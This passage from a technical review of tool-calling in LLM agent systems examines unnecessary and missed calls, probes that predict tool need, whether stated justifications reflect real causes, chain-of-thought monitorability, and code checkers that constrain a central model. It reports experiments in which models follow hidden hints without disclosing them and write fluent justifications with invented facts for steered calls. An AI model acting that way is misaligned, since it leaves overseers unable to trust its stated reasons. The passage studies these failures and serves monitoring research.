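The two families responded differently, which the averages don't show. Under the "expensive" prompt, both Llama models made over 20% fewer calls, and their overall accuracy rose by 2.0 and 1.1 points. They had made many more calls than the Qwen models to begin with, so they had more unnecessary calls to cut.

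Sun and colleagues also had the models reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. With this step, some Qwen models lost less accuracy in exchange for the savings on easy tasks. But Llama-3.1-8B described the calls it would make and almost never produced a valid one, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

Whether a call is unnecessary depends on the model as well as the task. Sun and colleagues report, as evidence of overuse, that the smallest model they tested, Qwen3-1.7B, made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. But that model could solve only about 37% of easy tasks without tools, so it probably needed many of those calls.

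### Predicting need before the model answers

Their proposed remedy uses the model's *hidden state*, the numbers inside the model after it reads the task and before it writes anything. They recorded which of 900 training tasks each model could solve without tools. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, to predict whether the model would need a tool.

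The probe scores a random task that needs a tool higher than a random task that doesn't 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would achieve 50%. Software then uses the probe's prediction to write the first sentence of the model's response, which announces either a direct answer or a tool call, and the model continues from there.

At the standard threshold, this cut calls by 38% on average and accuracy by 1.7 points. On hard tasks, it saved about 30 calls for each correct answer lost, compared with three for the "expensive" prompt. The results varied between models, with Llama-3.3-70B gaining 5.2 points of accuracy and Llama-3.1-8B losing 9.8.

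The probe can also correct for missed calls. In tasks with three dependent steps, the two Llama models made too few calls under the neutral prompt. With the probe at the same threshold, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,494 calls over 450 tasks instead of 985, and its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 79.7%.

The title's claim that models "already know" when they need tools is stronger than the evidence. The probe may partly detect surface features of a hard task, such as very long numbers or unfamiliar names, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out. The probe also works within each level of difficulty, which supports their interpretation. It also did better than asking the model directly whether it could manage without tools. When both methods used about 0.76 calls per task, Qwen3-4B reached 90.4% accuracy with the probe and 87.1% when the software relied on the model's answer.

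The method also needs access to the model's hidden state, which companies that sell a model only as an online service usually don't provide.

### Fewer calls or fewer missed calls

A central model usually has to choose before it knows whether a call will prove useful. Let $p$ be the probability that the call prevents an error, $L$ the cost of that error and $c$ the cost of the call. The call is worth making if

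$$pL > c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > c/L .$$

Suppose a call costs 1 cent, an error costs 50 cents, and $p$ is the chance that skipping the call causes an error. The model should call whenever $p$ is above 2%. If $p$ is 5% for every task, 95% of the calls will be unnecessary, but each is still worth making because it costs 1 cent and prevents an average of 2.5 cents in errors. So when errors are expensive, a high share of unnecessary calls doesn't prove that the model has bad judgement.

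Raising the threshold saves calls but causes more omissions. Sun and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B show how quickly omissions increase. The last column compares each row with the one above it.

| Probe threshold | Calls in 2,250 tasks | Accuracy | Calls saved per correct answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,216 | 91.1% | |
| 0.3 | 1,707 | 90.4% | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1,309 | 88.5% | 9 |
| 0.7 | 1,026 | 84.8% | 3 |
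| 0.9 | 657 | 74.7% | 1.6 |

Removing the first 509 calls lost almost no correct answers, but removing the last 369 lost about 227. A training penalty on calls also risks losing correct answers, and if the penalty is too large, the model may stop calling tools altogether.

The trade-off holds strictly only if the model's ability to recognise a needed call stays the same. Under the neutral prompt, Qwen3-4B made 2,118 calls and reached 89.2%, while the probe at a threshold of 0.3 made fewer calls and scored higher. Soni found a similar pattern across models. Qwen2.5-72B made no unnecessary calls on the controls and also skipped fewer needed tools than Llama-3.1-70B, which called tools on most controls.

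A model that makes few calls can also both repeat calls and leave out necessary ones. In Cao and colleagues' airline tasks, Kimi-K2-Thinking made the fewest calls of the three models, at 7.0 per task. It still repeated identical calls, and it left out an average of 0.70 actions from the benchmark's reference solution, compared with about 0.3 for each of the other two. Capping its calls would not have made it use them for the missing actions.

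An estimate of $p$ cannot justify leaving out a mandatory call. A bank must send its customer the Regulation E notice even if the dispute would succeed without it, and a patient's consent is required even if he would certainly have given it. Designers should exempt these calls from any budget or penalty and, where possible, use code to block the final action until the trace contains them.

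## Whether a stated justification explains the choice

A central model can give a reason that the trace fully supports, even though that reason played no part in its choice. There are three separate demands on a justification:

1. The central model states a reason.
2. The reason agrees with the record, meaning that the facts it cites are in the trace and count in favour of the choice.
3. The reason names what actually caused the choice, so the model would have chosen differently if that had been different.

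Suppose the airline assistant skips the call that confirms a cancellation and gives as its reason that the cancellation tool returned a success message. That message is in the trace and is a sensible reason to skip the call. But suppose also that the prompt describes calls as expensive, and that the assistant skips the confirmation just as often when the tool's reply is unclear. In that case, the real cause is the prompt. An auditor can't discover this from the one trace, because it would look the same if the stated reason were the true one.

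Checking the stated justification against the record is enough to decide whether this omission was acceptable. The cause of the omission matters for predicting later behavior, because the model will also skip the confirmation when a cancellation may have failed.

### ENWAR explains its calls after making them

ENWAR 3.0's full explanation comes too late to stop a bad call. The primed 3-billion-parameter model issues its calls within 222.7 milliseconds but takes 2.17 seconds to write its full response, and a 70-billion-parameter model takes up to 3.08 seconds. A reviewer who waited for the explanation before approving a call would miss the 300-millisecond limit. After 2.17 seconds, seven more sensor readings have arrived and a car at 50 km/h has moved 30 metres. Nazar and colleagues therefore run the explanation outside the control loop, where it serves as a justification and updates the memory.

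The timing also leaves the model little time to write out its reasoning before it chooses. If the model writes at a steady speed, the text of its calls is at most about a tenth as long as the explanation. Most of the explanation then describes a choice the model has already made, like the "reason" field in HuggingGPT. It may still be accurate, but it can't have influenced the calls it explains. A wrong explanation could affect later choices through the memory.

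The published scene doesn't show why the central model left out the radar. The model's first response cites the radar's degradation, the camera's clear view and the agreement with the policy, among other reasons. All of these favour the camera-only blockage predictor, so the choice would be the same whichever reason determined it. Neither the justification score in priming nor the reasoning correctness score can show which one did, because both are given to a response without changing any input.

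In its last response, the model proposes bringing back radar-based versions once the radar recovers, which implies that the radar's degradation decided the choice. The policy's reward gives some reason to doubt this. A healthy radar would raise the blockage predictor's F1 score by only 0.3 percentage points and add about 8 milliseconds of running time. If both running times count as penalties, with the same scaling as before, the camera alone scores 0.850 and the camera with a healthy radar scores 0.840. A policy that maximised this reward would recommend the camera alone whether or not the radar worked. If the central model simply followed that recommendation, the 42.1% degradation it cites would be real but would not be the cause of its choice. However, Nazar and colleagues list the F1 score of the camera with radar for the case where every sensor works, so the real system may behave differently.

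### Judgements that contradict the action

Nazar and colleagues write that the final action matched the system's judgement in each of their 13 difficult situations. Two rows of their table, both mentioned earlier, contradict this.

| Failed sensors | Stated judgement | Final action |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and GPS | LiDAR and radar are degraded; use camera and GPS | Radar for blockages; radar and LiDAR for the beam |
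| LiDAR and GPS | LiDAR and GPS are degraded; use camera and radar | Camera for blockages; camera and LiDAR for the beam |

The details suggest copying errors. The judgement in the first row repeats, almost word for word, the one for a failure of LiDAR and radar. In the second row, the action and both accuracy figures match those for a noisy radar, where the LiDAR works. The printed beam accuracy of 85.6% is for the camera with LiDAR, while the camera with radar reaches 84.2%. Another row, for a failed LiDAR alone, has a consistent judgement and action but gives the beam accuracy of a different sensor combination.

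If these are only printing errors, the system may have behaved correctly, but the table is poor evidence that its judgements match its actions. If the rows are accurate, both the judgement and the action need to be checked, because checking only one would miss either the false judgement in the first row or the use of a broken sensor in the second.

In the row for a noisy radar, the judgement and the action agree on using the camera and LiDAR for the beam. The noise explains why the system leaves out the radar, but not why it also leaves out the GPS, which works and would raise beam accuracy from 85.6% to 88.5%. In the published scene, where the camera, LiDAR and GPS were also working, the policy recommended all three.

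### Influences that the reasoning doesn't mention

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can test whether this reasoning reports the true cause of an answer by adding a hint to the input that suggests a particular answer. They then find the cases in which the model adopts that answer and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested 11 models this way in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeating an earlier experiment that had covered only Google's Gemini models. Each model got 60 hard science questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. A simple hint put a wrong answer in a tag near the question, while a complex hint gave a rule from which the model had to calculate the wrong answer.

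Every model chose the wrong answer more often with the simple hint. Dhoot and colleagues measured hidden influence as the share of questions on which a model followed the hint without mentioning it, minus the share on which it chose the hinted answer with no hint. This difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, this difference fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always disclosed this in its reasoning.

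A likely explanation is that a model can adopt a simple hint without writing anything, but a complex hint requires written steps. The experiment can't rule out that some models were unable to work out the complex hints or were less willing to follow them.

An upstream policy's recommendation, such as "camera only", resembles the simple hint because a central model can follow it without writing out any steps. The model's reasoning could therefore leave out the policy's influence, though this isn't inevitable. In further tests with five kinds of calculated hint, the rate at which models followed a hint without mentioning it never exceeded 30%, even where a model could have worked out the hint without writing out the steps.

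The final answer usually reveals less than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. A person who read only the answer would have learned of the hint in about a third of the cases.

A central model gets much of its information from tools, and models are less likely to acknowledge the influence of tool results than that of user messages. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions along with evidence of the user's preferences, such as their political views. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. When an answer followed the preference,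 a model judge checked whether the reasoning included a decision to adapt to it.

All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the preference came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. OLMo's gap is less alarming than it looks, because that model seldom followed preferences from tools in the first place. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculated

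$$U = F\,(1 - V),$$

where $F$ is the share of answers that follow the preference and $V$ is the share of those for which the reasoning records the decision. If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records 60% of these decisions, $U$ is 20%. This unrecorded influence was between 3 and 21 percentage points higher for tool results, again in every model.

Asking for better explanations did not reliably fix the problem. Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap in unrecorded influence narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because unrecorded influence from the user's message increased.

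These results concern opinions and styles of answer, and the researchers wrote the tool call themselves. The results are therefore evidence about how models report a tool's output, but not about how models explain their choice of tool.

### Decisions made before the reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the hidden states of two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, to predict whether the model would call a tool. Before either model had written any reasoning, the probes could usually tell the two outcomes apart. Given a random case that would end in a call and another that wouldn't, they scored the first higher more than 90% of the time on both benchmarks.

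This suggests that the models often lean towards a decision before they reason about it. However, as with Sun and colleagues' probe, the signal may come partly from features of the request, such as whether any available tool suits it.

Esakkiraja and colleagues then changed the hidden state directly. They averaged the hidden states $h$ from before the reasoning, separately for runs with a call ($\mu_+$) and without one ($\mu_-$), and added a multiple of the difference:

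$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative one pushes it away. The strongest settings reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. A similar change based on an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

In one example, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play music. After the change, it set the volume to 100, and its stated reasoning was that the volume function must be the right one. On one benchmark, the two model judges agreed on how to classify 58 of Qwen's new calls. In 53 of these, the reasoning relied on invented facts, inputs or user intentions.

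A model can thus write a fluent justification for a call that the researchers caused. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. It also doesn't show that the decision was final before the reasoning began, because the researchers kept applying the change while the model was writing.

Other results suggest that a model can form its decision through reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines a model that decides whether to intervene or abstain. For most of the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision little better than a classifier that used only the text. The probe's score then rose sharply to 0.976, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the model answered without reasoning, the probe scored 0.997 from the start.

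The timing may also depend on the type of mistake. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) tested a detector that predicted unneeded and missed calls from signals inside Qwen3 models. For unneeded calls by Qwen3-4B, the detector's average precision (1 is perfect) rose from 0.083 before the reasoning to 0.676 at the end. Missed calls were already fairly easy to predict before the reasoning, at 0.81 to 0.93 across the models. If this pattern holds more widely, a model's written reasoning will explain its unneeded calls better than its missed ones.

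### Reasoning that changes the action

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that an agent can act on its written reasoning. The agent had to move log files to an archive without touching any locked file. It was occasionally told that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked, so it had to work this out from earlier events. When Qwen3-8B ran without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one, compared with between 1.4% and 2.3% with reasoning.

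They then prepared pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. Qwen3-8B wrote its reasoning for each version, and the researchers swapped the two texts but left the correct history in each prompt. The model's action followed the reasoning it was given. When the file was locked, the model never moved it with the reasoning written for that version, but moved it in 43 of 114 pairs with the reasoning written for the unlocked version. It moved the file in 45 pairs when the file was actually unlocked.

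A second model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave similar results (41 of 104 pairs). But when the lock had changed since the start, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B and had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B. Reasoning that drives the action in one situation may therefore not drive it in another.

Mouseli and Moayedi also edited only the sentences about the lock in the model's reasoning, and this changed the move in just one pair. The move seems to depend more on the model's conclusion and plan than on the sentence that states the fact. An auditor who picks out "the file is unlocked" as the reason for the move may therefore have the wrong part of the text, even when the reasoning as a whole caused the move.

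A model's reasoning can also help a monitor without fully explaining the model's choice, a distinction that *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes explicit. If a central model writes that the policy recommends the camera but that it will use LiDAR, a monitor can see the departure from the policy, whatever the model's true motive. *Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025) found that monitors with access to a model's reasoning did better than monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

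Including the reasoning helped only slightly in tests by Gema and colleagues, who asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect answers that a model had adapted to a user's preference. With the reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. The reasoning raised its score by 0.010 to 0.019 when the preference came from the user's message and made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, gained 0.020 to 0.027 in every condition.

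### Testing a reason by changing one input

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes judging an explanation's faithfulness by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The observer can check the prediction by changing the input.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such experiments in *Would this change your answer?*, drawing 30 responses for each version of a prompt. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of results of a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, it made the error in only one of 30. The calculation was unchanged, so the misleading names were a cause of the error. In their evaluation, the researchers counted an edit as effective if it changed a behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed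 the rate by 15 or less.

The same method could show whether ENWAR's central model leaves out the radar because of its condition or because of the policy. The engineers would vary the two separately. For predicting blockages, the possible explanations imply different choices:

| Radar | Policy recommends | Radar's condition decides | Recommendation decides | Model needs both to favour radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
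| Degraded | Camera | Camera | Camera | Camera |
| Healthy | Camera | Camera and radar | Camera | Camera |
| Degraded | Camera and radar | Camera | Camera and radar | Camera |
| Healthy | Camera and radar | Camera and radar | Camera and radar | Camera and radar |

In the first row, which is the published scene, all three explanations imply the same choice. The last column shows why changing one input at a time isn't always enough. If a degraded radar and the policy's advice are each sufficient to exclude the radar, changing only one of them doesn't change the choice, so both would wrongly seem irrelevant.

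The test would have four steps.

1. Change the radar's flag, its percentage of degradation and any mention of its condition in the memory together, so that the input doesn't contradict itself.
2. Insert the recommendation by hand. If the engineers reran the policy, a new flag could change the recommendation as well.
3. Run each version about 30 times, and record the calls and the explanation each time.
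4. Compare how the choice and the stated reason change.

If the central model starts using the radar when it is healthy and stops citing degradation, then degradation was a real cause of its original choice. If the choice changes with the recommendation but the explanation mentions only the radar, the explanation is consistent with the record but omits the cause. If the choice never changes and the model gives a new reason each time, the reasons are probably rationalisations.

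Testing fifty scenes in four versions, 30 times each, requires 6,000 runs. At about 2.4 seconds per run, including the calls and the explanation, this would take about four hours on one graphics processor.

Some results would have to count as inconclusive. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses this label when an edit creates an impossible state or changes several meaningful things at once. Random variation is also a problem, because some choices change with almost any rewording. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out such unstable behaviour, and Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a filter for cases that are mostly noise in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

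Even a clear result covers only the inputs that the engineers thought to change. The order of the sensors in the prompt, for example, might matter without anyone suspecting it. The test also measures how often an input changes the choice over many runs, so it can't establish the cause of a particular past call. It doesn't reveal how the model processes the input internally, and tools for inspecting that processing can't yet replace this test. Karvonen and colleagues gave a model three such tools, and none helped it predict the results of these experiments better than the transcript alone.

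Finally, a stated reason can be accurate even when the choice is bad. For example, the classifier may flag a healthy radar by mistake, and the central model may leave out the radar and correctly explain that it did so because of the flag.

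## Rules in code that check or replace the central model's decisions

Engineers can limit a central model's choices without knowing why it makes them, which can take thousands of runs to find out. Ordinary code can compare each call with earlier calls, the upstream policy's recommendation and a list of required steps.

Such checks are common. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of systems built around language models, found that the program itself enforces 78% of the constraints developers had implemented. However, the code sometimes checks less than the prompt specifies. In TradingAgents, the prompt specifies at most eight market indicators with exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

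### From a warning to a decision in code

A warning leaves the whole decision with the central model. The software adds a sentence to the model's input, such as a note that the model has made the same call three times, and the model can ignore it. In ENWAR 3.0's published scene, the prompt included a warning that repeated calls would lose points, but the model still repeated two calls.

A stricter option is to hold a call back until the central model gives a reason for it. Because a model can write a fluent justification for almost any call, the check should look for evidence in the trace, not just a written reason. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes ECLoop, which tests whether a programming assistant's run contains the observations needed to justify a repair. An edit can obey every rule about permitted actions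 and still be premature if the assistant hasn't established that the program needs the change.

*NOMOS* (2026) translates a written policy into rules that block a tool call either while a condition holds or until it holds. One of its airline rules blocks flight changes for basic economy tickets. The rules rely only on facts from tool results and the user's messages, so the central model can't unblock a call by writing that the user has agreed. Each confirmation covers one attempt, so retrying a failed change requires a new one. When a rule blocks a call, the model receives the text of the rule and can plan again.

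Other systems block calls differently. *Agentao* (2026) can allow a call, deny it or ask for confirmation first. *MENTOR* (2026) can send its verdict to the model as text, or change the probabilities of the next tokens while the model is writing a tool's name and inputs, to steer it away from writing an unsafe call. *Soteria* (2026) lets the model propose a call but carries it out only after checking its exact inputs. If a cancellation then returns a booking that is still active, the whole system stops because the tool hasn't met its specification.

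Blocking a call can also help the task succeed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small Python checks of a call's inputs and the current database can raise the success rate, because a wrong change to the database can make the rest of the task impossible.

The last option is to make the decision in code, so that the central model never faces the choice.

### A checker for ENWAR 3.0

The following checker covers all three failures. It keeps a ledger of past calls, compares each call with the policy's recommendation, and adds any required call that is missing. For the beam and blockage predictors, `inputs` is the list of sensors.

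```
ledger = {}        # calls already approved, by specialist, inputs and reading

review(calls, reading, recommended, required):
    approved = []
    for call in calls:
        advice = recommended.get(call.specialist)
        if advice and call.inputs != advice:
            log(call, advice, call.reason)
            if call.reason is empty:
                call.inputs = advice          # undo an unexplained departure
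        key = (call.specialist, call.inputs, reading)
        if key in ledger:
            continue                          # drop the repeat, reuse the result
        ledger[key] = call
        approved.append(call)
    for name in required:
        if ledger has no call to name for this reading:
            approved.append(default_call(name))   # fill an omission
    return approved
```

The checker corrects the calls itself instead of sending them back to the central model. ENWAR's model takes up to 222.7 milliseconds to issue its calls, so a second attempt could bring the total to about 445 milliseconds, past the 300-millisecond limit. The model would also have to include any reason for a call in the call itself, because its full explanation arrives about two seconds later, which is also past the limit. If a lookup fails, the software should delete the lookup's entry from the ledger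 so that a retry can go through.

In the published scene, the model's first response contains six calls, including two each to the blockage and handover specialists. The example doesn't show whether the repeats had the same inputs. If they did, the checker would drop both and run the other four calls. If the second blockage call had used the camera and LiDAR without a reason, the checker would first change it to the recommended camera and then drop it as a repeat. The second response calls each specialist once, so the checker would leave it unchanged. The checker would also accept leaving out the radar, because that matches the recommendation.

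Variations on the scene show where the checker's judgement ends.

| Central model's calls | Checker's action | What the checker cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| Blockage specialist again, after a new reading | Runs it again | Whether the scene has changed enough to matter |
| Camera and LiDAR for blockages, no reason | Switches to the camera | Whether LiDAR would have helped |
| Camera and LiDAR for blockages, reason "dark image" | Allows and logs the call | Whether darkness was the real reason, or a good one |
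| No blockage call | Adds the call | Whether the list of required calls is complete |

The checker doesn't read explanations, so it would also miss the faulty comparison of beam angles in the response that scored 9.1. An engineer could add a rule for beam angles, but only after thinking of that mistake. The checker would also miss a false sensor flag, because the policy, the central model and the checker could all treat a healthy sensor as one to leave out.

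By the break-even rule, undoing unexplained departures from the policy helps only if the policy is right more often than the central model in those cases. Nobody has measured this for ENWAR, but the checker's log would provide cases for the comparison.

If the four yes-or-no flags are the policy's only inputs, an engineer could fill in the `recommended` table before the system is switched on by running the policy once for each of the 16 combinations of flags. People could then read every recommendation the policy could make and test the doubtful ones in simulation. The checker would also compare calls with the stored recommendations, so it would detect a call that departed from the policy because the central model misread it.

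This works only because the flags leave out so much detail. If each sensor's degradation were recorded as a whole percentage from 0 to 100, there would be $101^4$, or about 104 million, situations.

### Duplicate actions after a timeout

A ledger isn't enough when a call changes something outside the system and the assistant can't tell whether the call succeeded. Suppose an assistant asks a server to send a customer a welcome message, and the server sends it, but the reply gets lost and the assistant receives a timeout error. If the checker allows a retry, the customer gets two messages, but blocking the retry would leave the customer with none if the first attempt had failed.

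In August 2026, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana proposed checking an action's effect before retrying it (*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*). Their software sits between the model and its tools.

1. It sends the action with an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets the server recognise a second copy of the same request.
2. If the reply clearly reports success or failure, the software accepts it.
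3. If the reply is missing or unclear, the software waits and then reads the current state.
4. If the intended effect is there, it reports success without retrying.
5. If the effect is absent, it sends the action again with the same key. If the state is inconclusive, it waits and checks again.

The check has to cover everything the action was meant to change. An invoice may exist in the database but lack its amount, so checking only that the invoice exists would miss a half-finished action.

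The printed algorithm has a mistake. After a retry, it reads the response only if another round of its loop remains. The tests allowed one retry, which means one round in the printed version, so the software would report failure even if the retry succeeded. A final check after the loop would fix this, and the code used in the tests may already include one.

Mansoor and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, running 25 trials of each combination below. The chance of a timeout was 5% at the low fault level, 20% at medium and 35% at high. The simulation also included other faults, such as delayed updates.

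| Task | Fault level | Duplicates, direct retry | Duplicates, effect check | Success, direct retry | Success, effect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Activate a customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Activate a customer | High | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record an invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Record an invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
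| Record an invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

Duplicates fell in every row. Mansoor and colleagues call the reduction significant in all settings, but the p-values for customer activation at the low and medium levels are 0.050 and 0.062, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The comparison also favours the new method somewhat, because the direct-retry prompt told the model not to check the state first.

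The success rates are harder to interpret. Activating a customer included sending exactly one welcome message. Yet at the high fault level, 72% of the direct-retry runs produced a duplicate and 64% succeeded, so at least 36% succeeded despite producing a duplicate. Either those duplicates involved a different action, or success didn't depend on the number of messages.

A separate test suggests that the check matters more than the retry. Checking without retrying gave about 80% success and 20% duplicates, checking and then retrying gave 72% and 28%, and retrying directly gave 58% and 42%. When repeating an action could do harm, as with a payment, it may therefore be safer to report an unconfirmed result to a person than to retry automatically.

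### Reminders that stop a symptom

Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) ran the largest of these tests of warnings in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*. Their software, ToolPulse, monitors a programming assistant and adds a message when its tool calls look unproductive. It can also stop an edit to a file the assistant has never opened. Three language models each tried to fix 90 bugs in Python, C++ and Java programs, once without help and once with each of four kinds of message, for a total of 1,350 runs. The messages were a short reminder, a reminder with fixed advice, the short reminder in a structured format, and advice from a second language model.

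ToolPulse flagged a repeated call when a model requested the same tool with the same inputs three times in a row. This happened 164 times, in 34 of the 1,080 assisted runs. The model stopped repeating the call after the message in 80 cases and continued in 84. Only 20 events (12%) counted as a substantive correction, which for repeated calls meant that the model didn't start another series of repeats later in the run.

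Even the 80 cases may overstate the effect of the messages, because Yang and colleagues don't report how often repetition stopped by itself in the 270 unassisted runs of the main test. In their pilot study, which flagged a call after two identical requests, all three repeats in the unassisted runs ended at the next step, so they raised the threshold to three.

Messages about repeated errors seemed to work better. The assistant changed its approach in 100 of the 110 cases that a model judge considered valid. The most common message warned that several recent stretches of work looked alike, and the judge considered it mistaken in 700 of its 1,841 uses (38%).

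Despite these changes in behaviour, the number of successful repairs hardly moved.

| Assistance | Bugs fixed, out of 270 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 101 |
| Short reminder | 105 |
| Reminder with fixed advice | 104 |
| Reminder in a structured format | 99 |
| Advice from a second model | 103 |

With the short reminder, the assistants fixed 15 bugs that they had failed to fix without help, but failed on 11 that they had fixed before. Each combination ran only once, so chance could easily produce a net gain of four.

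One reason is that repetition is often a symptom of another problem, such as the model's failure to identify what is wrong with the program. The reminder stops the repeated search but doesn't supply the diagnosis, so the model may make a different call that is just as useless. Another reason is that exact repeats were rare. They occurred in about 3% of the assisted runs, so eliminating them could have raised the repair rate by at most about three percentage points.

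Messages can also interrupt useful work. In one pilot task, a testing program was missing. The unassisted model installed it, while a model that received a message about the error first wrote a workaround and returned to the installation only after further failures.

### Predicting failure and knowing when to intervene

A repeated call may be a good sign that a run will fail and still be a poor guide to when to step in. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, express the difference as

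$$\tau_i(h) = Q_i(h) - Q_{\text{continue}}(h),$$

where $h$ is the run so far, $Q_i$ is the expected result after intervention $i$, and $Q_{\text{continue}}$ is the expected result if the model carries on. Both include costs. A failure predictor estimates only how likely the model is to fail if it carries on, whereas the decision depends on the difference.

Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth −1, quitting is worth 0, and handing the task to a stronger model subtracts 0.05. Two runs each have a 90% chance of failing if they continue, so continuing is worth $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$ in both. The stronger model would succeed 80% of the time in the first run, so handing it over is worth $0.8 - 0.2 - 0.05 = 0.55$. It would succeed only 10% of the time in the second, so handing that over is worth $0.1 - 0.9 - 0.05 = -0.85$. A failure predictor gives both runs the same score, even though the best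 decision is to hand over the first and quit the second.

Zhang and colleagues compared continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They replayed runs to a chosen point and tried each option from there. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%.

They then trained the same kind of predictor on two different targets. Decisions based on predicting failure fell short of the best available option by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.094 for decisions based on predicting the result of intervening. In another test, an adjustment cut the average error of a model's confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but the decisions based on that score did not improve.

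The advantage persisted on 300 new tasks with a real model, GPT-5.4, taking over. A controller that had learned from the outcomes of interventions handed over 35% of the tasks and reached 45% success. A rule that intervened whenever failure seemed likely handed over 48% and reached 37% success. Handing over every task gave 40% success.

The gains were small on school maths problems and uncertain on multi-step factual questions, where the intervention only had the same model check its answer. The method also needs an environment that engineers can replay from the same point. Both limits matter for a tool like ToolPulse, whose developers could replay a repeated call with and without the reminder to find out when it helps.

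### Matching the remedy to the failure

In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) describe software that chooses its intervention by the type of failure. After a timeout, it waits and retries or finds a substitute tool. It repairs invalid inputs, fetches outdated information again, and looks for an independent source when results contradict each other. If the system keeps repeating actions without progress, the software ends the loop, plans again from an earlier point or passes the task on. Each attempt uses part of a fixed budget.

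In a simulation with 100 tasks, this approach succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for simple retries and 93.8% for starting again with a new plan. The differences were larger when each method had only one recovery attempt, with success rates of 94.0%, 85.3% and 88.2% respectively. In a related test, removing the step that identifies the type of failure lowered success from 99.3% to 95.7%, so the gain came largely from choosing a suitable remedy.

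The simulation used no live language model, and its faults came from a fixed list that the remedies were designed to cover. The list consisted of faults in tools and information, such as timeouts and incomplete replies. It didn't include redundant calls, ignored recommendations or omissions by the central model. When Babu and Agrawal added a live model in 90 runs, all three methods succeeded every time, so the test couldn't rank them.

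Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services*, address redundant calls directly. Before each step, their controller scores five options: answer, search, call another tool, check, or stop. The score for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$U(a \mid s) = \text{Gain} - \lambda_1\,\text{StepCost} - \lambda_2\,\text{Uncertainty} - \lambda_3\,\text{Redundancy},$$

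and the controller takes the option with the highest score. Code does the arithmetic, but the language model itself estimates the gain and the uncertainty.

On 200 questions that required combining several facts, the scored controller had an F1 score of 0.236 and used 1,294 tokens per question. ReAct, the loop of thoughts and actions described earlier, leaves the choice to the model and scored 0.266 with 547 tokens. Asking the model for new estimates before every step probably accounts for some of the controller's extra tokens.

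A version that compared actions by meaning used 10.6% fewer tokens than the basic controller, though still more than twice as many as ReAct. It lowered the average number of tool calls from 1.56 to 1.40, but redundant calls only fell from 0.44 to 0.43, so almost all the calls it saved were ones the researchers hadn't counted as redundant. The model's estimates also predicted the quality of the final answer weakly at best. The correlation was 0.15 for the estimated gain and 0.01 for the uncertainty, where 1 would be a perfect match. Using a formula makes the decision easier to inspect, but it can't make up for poor estimates.

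### Should code control the loop?

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that engineers shouldn't give a language model control of the loop.

1. Looping, branching and stopping must happen exactly as specified.
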